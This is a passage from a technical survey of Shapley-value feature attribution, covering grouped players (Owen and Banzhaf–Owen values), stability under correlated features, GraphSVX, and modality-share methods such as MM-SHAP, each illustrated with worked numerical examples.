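The Banzhaf–Owen value replaces both Shapley weights with plain averages, as the Banzhaf value does for single players. It equals the Owen value in every game in the table, because the two sets of weights are the same when there are at most two groups and each has at most two members.

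With larger groups it loses both efficiency and the quotient-game property. Suppose a game is worth 6 if all four players are present and 0 otherwise, and the groups are {1,2,3} and {4}. Each of the first three players gets 6 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.75, or 2.25 in total, but their group gets 3 when treated as a single player. Using plain averages between groups and Shapley weights within them gives each of the three players 1, so their total matches the group's 3.

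Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) express these rules and the two-step Shapley value in a common two-stage form in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. The two-step Shapley value gives each player its Shapley value in a game confined to its own group, then splits the rest of the group's earnings equally among the members. It has the quotient-game property but violates the null player axiom. In the ends game it gives (1.5, 1.5, 3), so player 2 receives 1.5 despite contributing nothing.

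### Stability under correlated features

Much of the work by Miroshnikov and colleagues concerns a problem with marginal attributions. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two nearly identical readings of one quantity, that $x_3$ is independent of them, and that all three have mean 0. The models

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3$$

then make nearly the same predictions for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. But for the input (1, 1, 1), the marginal attributions are (1, 1, 1) at $\alpha = 0$ and (2, 0, 1) at $\alpha = 1$. A bank that retrains its model could end up giving customers different reasons for the same decision. The conditional attributions stay close to (1, 1, 1) throughout.

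Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that this difference is general. When distance is measured as the root mean square difference over the data, two models' conditional Shapley attributions are never further apart than their predictions. Marginal attributions have no such limit if some combinations of two features' values are far rarer in the data than they would be under independence.

In one of their examples, the underlying quantity has a standard deviation of 1, and each reading adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model $10(x_1 - x_2)$ has a variance of only 0.02, but the variances of its marginal attributions, $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, total about 200. When both readings equal 1, the model returns 0, but the attributions are +10 and −10.

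Putting the two readings in one group removes the problem, since the effects of +10 and −10 cancel. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove two results about when grouping works:

- If the groups are independent of one another and each group is a player, the marginal and conditional versions give the same attributions for every model. The marginal version never breaks up a group, and knowing the values in one group says nothing about the others. The group attributions are therefore as stable as conditional ones.
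- If the analyst sums single-feature attributions instead, the two versions are certain to agree only if the model is also a sum of separate terms, one for each group.

The earlier example of a product with a copied feature shows why the second result needs its extra condition. The conditional version gave the second feature and its copy 1 each, for a sum of 2. If the model ignores the copy, the marginal version gives them 3 and 0, for a sum of 3. If the two features form one player, that player gets 3 in both versions.

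The Owen value preserves this stability for each group's total, because of the quotient-game property, but not for the attributions to its individual members. The models $f_\alpha$ have no interactions, so their marginal Owen values equal their Shapley values, and the split between the two readings still moves from (1, 1) to (2, 0).

### Choosing groups from data

The first result requires independent groups, so Miroshnikov and colleagues group features by statistical dependence instead of meaning. They measure the dependence between two features with the maximal information coefficient (MIC). To compute it, they divide the scatter plot of the two features into a grid and calculate how much a point's row helps predict its column, with a penalty for fine grids. MIC ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only for independent features. An algorithm then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, where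 the distance between clusters is the average of 1 − MIC over all pairs of features with one from each cluster.

They tested this on seven artificial variables. Three were the square, the sine and half the value of a fourth, $X_0$, with noise added. Two more were the coordinates of points on a noisy circle, and the last was independent of everything else. With merging stopped at a distance of 0.7, the method recovered the three intended groups. With ordinary correlation and the same cut-off, it joined only $X_0$ with half its value and left the other five variables ungrouped, because correlation misses curved relationships.

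This test favours the method because the groups are clear and the cut-off suits them. The method also measures dependence only between pairs of features. If two features record independent tosses of a fair coin and a third records whether the tosses matched, each pair of features is independent, yet any two determine the third, so no measure of pairwise dependence would group them.

### Sampling

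Grouping also reduces the computation needed for exact attributions to single features. With thirty features in six groups of five, calculating the Owen values for one group involves combining each of the 32 sets of other groups with each of the 32 sets of its own members, which gives 1,024 coalitions. All six groups together require at most 6,144.

In the marginal version, each coalition's value is also an average over a background data set, which multiplies the number of model runs. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids computing this average separately for every coalition. For the Owen value, each sample draws a set of other groups, a set of members from the feature's own group and one row of background data. Absent features take their values from that row,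 and the method measures how much the output changes when the feature joins the sampled features.

With $K$ samples, the typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the number of runs grows in proportion to $K$. Sampling $K$ coalitions and averaging each over $K$ rows has an error of the same order but needs about $K^2$ runs. For $K$ = 10,000, that is about 100 million runs instead of tens of thousands. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already drawn coalitions and data together for the Shapley value. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues extend this joint sampling to group players and two-stage values, and prove the rate of convergence. The error fell at the predicted rate in their experiments on synthetic data.

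Halving the error still takes four times as many samples. If each feature's value is also estimated from its own random draws, the estimates for a group's members add up only approximately to the group's value.

### Groups within groups

Groups can contain smaller groups, as a sentence contains phrases and a phrase contains words. A tree can represent this nesting, and the Owen value extends to trees by requiring the members of every branch to arrive together. The partition explainer in the SHAP software uses this extension. Miroshnikov and colleagues build similar explanations on the tree from their clustering, where features are more closely related if their branches join at a smaller distance.

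In terms of dividends, the credit for an interaction splits equally wherever the inputs involved lie on different branches. The result can therefore depend heavily on the tree. These are the attributions for the product game:

| Tree | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join 1 and 2 first | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Join 2 and 3 first | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Join 1 and 3 first | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

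Suppose the inputs are the words "not very good", and the 6 points appear only when all three words are present. A tree that joins "very" and "good" first gives half the credit to "not", while a tree that joins the words from left to right gives half to "good". Averaging over the three trees gives the Shapley values, (2, 2, 2).

The differences grow as the tree gets deeper. If four inputs are all necessary for an output of 6, a balanced tree with two pairs gives each input 1.5. A tree that adds one input at a time gives (0.75, 0.75, 1.5, 3), so the last input gets four times as much as the first. However, the choice of tree doesn't change the attributions if the model's interactions never involve more than two inputs.

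A user of the partition explainer can inspect the tree, but in Deep SHAP the order of the network's calculations can act as a hidden tree. Sundararajan and Najmi compare two networks that compute the same product, one as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ and the other as $x_1(x_2x_3)$. Deep SHAP gives them exactly the attributions in the first two rows of the table. In the first network, the last step multiplies $x_1x_2$ by $x_3$, so Deep SHAP gives each of these two factors half the credit. It then divides the half for $x_1x_2$ equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

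But here nobody chose the groups because the inputs belonged together. They come only from the network's internal arithmetic.

### Crediting a coalition as a unit

All these methods take the groups as given. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, ask how to tell whether a model treats a set of inputs as a unit. For example, a language model may receive "raining" as two tokens, "rain" and "-ing", and an analyst has to decide whether to score the tokens or the word.

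Their score for a coalition $S$ counts only interactions that involve all its members:

$$\varphi(S) = |S| \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m_\wedge(T) + m_\vee(T)}{|T|}.$$

The AND interaction $m_\wedge(T)$ works like a dividend and appears only when all of $T$ is present, while the OR interaction $m_\vee(T)$ appears when any member of $T$ is present. If the five tokens of "raining cats and dogs" together produce its meaning, the coalition of "rain" and "-ing" gets 2/5 of the effect.

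Zheng and colleagues prove that the sum of the members' Shapley values equals this score plus a second part, which they call the conflict. The conflict comes from interactions that involve some members of $S$ but not all. In the three small games, every interaction is an AND interaction, and the results for {1,2} are as follows:

| Game | Sum of Shapley values | Coalition score | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
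| Product | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ends | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pairs | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inputs 1 and 2 form a unit in the product game, which always uses them together, but not in the ends game, where input 1 works only with input 3. The score is useful for checking a proposed group but poor for dividing a prediction. In the ends game, {1,2} gets 0 and {3} gets 3, which leaves half of the 6 points unassigned. A group can also score 0 when its members are important. In the model $3x_1 + 3x_3$, {1,3} gets 0 although it produces the entire output.

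Zheng and colleagues turn the comparison into three measures of how well a coalition works as a unit. They tested the measures on synthetic functions, text, images and positions in the board game Go, and report that the results matched human intuition and the understanding of Go players. This agreement is weak evidence about the models, since a network may combine words or stones in ways that people would not.

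The score also depends on how one divides the output between AND and OR interactions. For the two redundant features worth 5 each and 5 together, using only AND interactions gives the pair a score of −5, which is its dividend. A single OR interaction of 5 describes the same game but gives the pair a score of 5. Both descriptions give the same Shapley values. Zheng and colleagues choose the division that minimizes the total size of the interactions, which here selects the OR interaction and treats the two features as a unit.

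## Splitting credit between inputs of different kinds

A group can also contain everything of one kind, such as all the pixels of a photograph or all the words of its caption. The total can still be split between inputs this different, because every attribution is measured in the units of the model's output. If a word and a pixel each raise a classifier's score by 2 points, they have contributed equally. Deciding what counts as one player is harder, since a photograph has thousands of pixels and its caption may have only ten words.

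### Nodes and features in one game

GNNs raise this problem because their predictions depend on both nodes and feature columns. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) treats both as players in one game. In its main case, the prediction is about a single target node, such as the topic of one article in a citation network, and the players are the target's own features and all the other nodes. An absent feature takes its average value over the data set, and an absent node loses all its edges. If removing these edges cuts off a present node from the target, the method restores a shortest path between them and gives the intermediate nodes average features.

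Using only the target node's features prevents players from overlapping. If every node and every feature column were a player, each cell of the feature table would belong to two players. For predictions about a whole graph, which have no target node, GraphSVX explains either the nodes or the features, but not both.

The same axioms apply when the inputs include both nodes and features. Efficiency constrains their total credit, and symmetry requires equal credit for a node and a feature that are interchangeable.

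The sampling method, however, treats the two kinds differently. To save computation, GraphSVX tries combinations of features with no other nodes present, and combinations of nodes with all features present. With ten features and ten nodes, that means at most 2,048 coalitions instead of about a million. Duval and Malliaros justify the shortcut with an extra axiom called relative efficiency. If $F$ is the set of features and $M$ the set of other nodes, it requires

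$$\sum_{j \in F} \phi_j = v(F), \qquad \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i = v(F \cup M) - v(F).$$

In other words, the features always arrive before the nodes, and the nodes get all the credit for any effect that needs both.

Relative efficiency can contradict symmetry. Suppose a network adds 6 points to an account's fraud score only if the account is new, its transfers are large and one particular neighbour has sent it money. The two account features add nothing to the score without the neighbour, so relative efficiency gives them 0 and gives the neighbour 6. But all three inputs are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry require 2 each, and no rule can satisfy all three axioms.

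Duval and Malliaros report that the shortcut gave identical explanations in practice. We can expect this if nodes and features rarely interact, but not in general. In their tests on two citation networks, they added useless features or useless nodes and checked that few of them ranked highly. These tests could not have revealed the problem, because they compared features only with features and nodes only with nodes.

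### The number of columns

Even without the shortcut, the joint game has a problem, because the neighbour's share depends on how the table divides the same information into columns. Suppose the table stores the account's opening date as a year and a month, and the transfers as an amount and a currency, so that two columns become four. If the network needs all four, there are five interchangeable players instead of three, and the neighbour's share falls from 2 to 1.2.

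| Rule | Two columns: node, features | Four columns: node, features |
|---|---|---|
| One joint game | 2, 4 | 1.2, 4.8 |
| Kinds first, then members | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Features before nodes, as in GraphSVX's sampling | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |

The middle row is the Owen value with the nodes in one group and the features in the other. The neighbour adds 6 if the features arrive first and 0 if they arrive second, an average of 3.

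The joint game treats each column as a contributor equal to a node. This is reasonable if the columns record separate facts, but not if they are parts of one date. Dividing credit between kinds first assumes that the number of columns depends only on how the data was stored, which can also be wrong. If the score depended on one feature and three neighbours, the feature would get 3 and each neighbour only 1, although the fraud needed all three people.

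Efficiency and symmetry cannot determine which set of players to use, because they apply only once the players are fixed. The three-player and five-player games are different games, and the joint attributions in each satisfy both axioms.

A new axiom could connect the games by requiring every other player's attribution to stay the same when several columns, all of them needed, replace one column, but it would conflict with efficiency and symmetry. Suppose a score of 6 needs both a node and a column, so efficiency and symmetry give each 3. If two needed columns replace the original one, the new axiom requires the node to keep 3, while efficiency and symmetry require each of the three players to get 2. The Owen value avoids this conflict by applying symmetry only within and between groups.

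The analyst then has to decide what counts as a kind. Suppose an effect of 6 appears only when a video, a question and a list of possible answers are all present. Splitting it equally between video and text gives 3 to each. Treating the question and the answers as separate kinds gives 2 to each of the three, which raises the text's total to 4.

These choices matter only when players of different kinds interact. As with other groups, the joint game and the Owen value can differ only if an interaction involves at least three players. GraphSVX's sampling can differ from both even when just one node and one feature interact, because it gives the node all of their joint effect.

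### Shares for images and text

Researchers who study models of images and text call each kind of input a modality. *MM-SHAP* (2022), by Parcalabescu and Frank, computes Shapley values for pieces of the image and the text, and reports the text's share as

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}.$$

The rest is the image's share. The score doesn't depend on whether the model is right, so researchers can also use it on models that fail at their task. For example, Parcalabescu and Frank tested versions of the vision-language model ALBEF on the VALSE benchmark. A version trained to answer questions had an average text share of 62.4 per cent, although it labelled every caption as false. A version trained to locate described objects had an average text share of 56.0 per cent.

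Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. Suppose that one patch of an image adds 5 to a score, another subtracts 5, and the caption adds 1. The image's attributions cancel, so the whole change of 1 comes from the caption, yet the image gets a share of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The shares would be the same if the caption subtracted 1. Dividing by the total of the absolute values makes the shares sum to 100 per cent, but efficiency requires attributions to sum to the change in the output.

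*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) keeps the signs of the values. It treats video, audio and text as three players and measures a model's accuracy when some of them are corrupted. Audio had a negative value for seven of the ten models on the synthetic data. For Google's Gemini 2.0, the values were 0.07 for video, −0.24 for audio and 0.25 for text, so intact audio lowered accuracy on average. Taking absolute values would have given audio a 43 per cent share, almost as much as text. The benchmark omits percentage shares whenever a value is negative.

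Shares also depend on how finely the image is divided. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which measures interactions between patches and words, puts $m$ patches and $n$ pieces of text into one set of $m + n$ players. Halving the side of each patch quadruples $m$, so a 224-by-224-pixel image that has 49 patches at 32 pixels a side has 196 at 16. If an effect needed every patch and every word of a ten-word caption, this change would reduce the caption's share from 17 to 5 per cent.

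*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* tries to correct for this by averaging the absolute values within each modality before computing the shares. The players are the frames of a video and the words of a multiple-choice question and its answers. The correction reversed some rankings. The table gives the results for the model FrozenBiLM on 50 questions from the EgoSchema data set, with ten frames per video.

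| Way of combining | Video | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the players | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Average per player | 31% | 46% | 23% |

The answers range from the largest share to the smallest. The paper presents its scores as independent of a modality's length, but the average depends on length. Adding ten blank frames that the model ignores leaves the video's sum unchanged but halves its average. Averaging helps in the fraud example, where it gives nodes and features equal shares with either two or four columns. It makes the split worse in a model that simply adds up its inputs. Suppose a node and a column contribute 3 each. Replacing the column with two columns worth 1.5 each lowers the features' share of the averages from 50 to 33 per cent. Treating each kind of input as a single player gives equal shares in all these cases.

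### Reporting the joint effect separately

Splitting credit between two modalities also means dividing any effect that needs both. In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) criticise MM-SHAP for discarding interactions as well as direction. They use information theory to measure the information about the output that is in one modality's internal representation but not the other's. This separates unique information from joint information, but their final score uses only the unique part. If the output is 1 exactly when two yes-or-no inputs differ, neither input has any unique information, so the score is 0 divided by 0.

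A simpler solution is to give the joint effect its own number. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, do this with a game whose two players are the image and the text. Their reference is a generated image and text, altered so that the classifier's decision changes. They then restore the original image, the original text or both, and record the score of the original decision. The method reports the game's three dividends, which for two players are also the Shapley–Taylor scores of order 2. The dividends keep their signs and add up to the full change in the score. For the fraud score, with nodes as one player and features as the other, they would be 0, 0 and 6, regardless of the number of columns. This would show that the effect requires both nodes and features, which the split of 3 and 3 does not show.

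Hasić and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for which they controlled which input the predictions relied on. Each example paired a coloured digit with a text record containing a number independent of the digit. They trained one classifier to predict only the digit and another to predict only the number, then explained each classifier's predictions on 100 examples. To compare the method with others, they converted its terms to shares of the summed absolute values.

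| Method | Digit classifier: image, text, joint | Correct modality ranked first | Number classifier: image, text, joint | Correct modality ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 45.0, 55.0, – | 28% | 35.4, 64.6, – | 97% |
| KernelSHAP, combined by modality | 63.1, 36.9, – | 99.7% | 51.6, 48.4, – | 40% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2, 1.8, 7.0 | 100% | 2.0, 91.9, 6.1 | 100% |
| Hasić and colleagues | 87.7, 4.9, 7.3 | 100% | 4.8, 88.5, 6.7 | 100% |

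MM-SHAP gave the text more than half the credit in a classifier trained to read only the image. KernelSHAP gave the image too much credit in the classifier trained to read only the text, although both methods estimate Shapley values for small parts of the input. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also reports a joint term, did as well as the new method, so the generated references are unlikely to explain the improvement over MM-SHAP. The references do give users a concrete change to the image or text that they can inspect.

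Hasić and colleagues also tested a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on questions about 47 published dermatology cases. Text received an average share of 29.8 per cent in the cases with the shortest descriptions and 52.7 per cent in those with the longest. The text was always one player, so a larger number of text players cannot explain the increase. Longer descriptions probably contained more of the evidence, but the cases also differed in other ways, and nobody knew the correct shares.

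As Hasić and colleagues acknowledge, these shares again don't show signs or cancellation. If an image and a text are redundant, so that either alone is worth 5 and both together are also worth 5, the image and text terms are 5 each and the interaction term is −5, but all three get a share of one third.

### Credit for a test that nobody performed

Attributions still depend on the reference when each modality is treated as one player. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) shows how much this can matter in medicine. The study's models used records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment to predict who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The six players were brain structure from magnetic resonance imaging, amyloid scans, spinal-fluid tests, genotype, cognitive tests and demographics. Six players form only 64 coalitions,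 so Kamalov could compute exact Shapley values.

Kamalov hid every combination of the first four modalities, had the model predict without them, and measured the share of absolute attribution that went to the hidden modalities. He compared five ways of handling missing data and two references: a single input with every value set to its average, and a sample of other patients.

| What the model received for a hidden modality | Average input as reference | Sample of patients as reference |
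|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0% | 17.8% |
| Values estimated from the patient's other data | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Average values and a flag for missing data | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| A learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Nothing | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The zero in the first row follows from the null player axiom. A hidden modality has average values in both the patient's record and the reference, so adding it to a coalition changes nothing. When the reference is the sample instead, the values no longer match. Suppose a model returns a risk of 1 if amyloid is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, the average level is below the threshold, and 40 per cent of patients are above it. For a patient without a scan, the model fills in the average and returns 0. The average risk in the sample is 0.4, so the scan gets an attribution of −0.4, as if a good result had lowered the risk.

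Kamalov regards any credit for an unobserved modality as unfaithful, and the zero as an artefact of the reference. This is right for a doctor who wants to know which of the patient's results mattered, although that doctor benefits from a reference that gives missing tests no credit. A developer might instead want to know how much the filled-in value changed the prediction, and the −0.4 is informative for that purpose.

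### Several outputs

Attributions to different kinds of input can share a total because they have the same unit, but different kinds of output usually have different units. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 15,931 samples to predict a person's age, sex and score on an index of metabolic risk from 75 blood and clinical measurements. Each coalition of measurements therefore has a vector of three values, and each measurement receives a vector of three attributions.

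Biccari and colleagues require the four axioms to hold for these vectors and prove that only the ordinary Shapley value, computed separately for each output, satisfies them. The attributions for age therefore cannot depend on the predictions for sex or risk, even though one network produces all three.

The earlier uniqueness proof still works if the number $c$ in the game $c\,u_T$ is replaced by a vector. Each member of $T$ gets $c/|T|$, so if one entry of $c$ is 0, that entry is 0 in every input's attribution.

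Linearity is again essential. Suppose the predicted sex is the same for every coalition. Without linearity, a rule could still give one measurement +1 and another −1 for that output. Their sum would be correct, and if the two measurements affected the other outputs differently, the rule would violate neither symmetry nor the null player axiom.

The result follows almost directly from Shapley's theorem, but it shows what a method must give up to link the outputs. Biccari and colleagues mention three possibilities: requiring efficiency only for a weighted combination of the outputs, relaxing additivity, or adding preferences among the outputs.

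With fixed weights, the combination is a single output and has ordinary Shapley values. By linearity, each Shapley value is the same weighted sum of the separate attributions, so combining them adds no information about the model. The weights only express the analyst's view of how many years of age are worth one point of risk.

Another option is to score each measurement by the length of its attribution vector. If one measurement adds only 3 years and another adds only 4 points of risk, their scores are 3 and 4. The scores total 7, but the length of the whole change is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so efficiency fails. The ranking also depends on the units. If age is measured in months, the first measurement's score becomes 36 and it ranks above the second, although the model hasn't changed.
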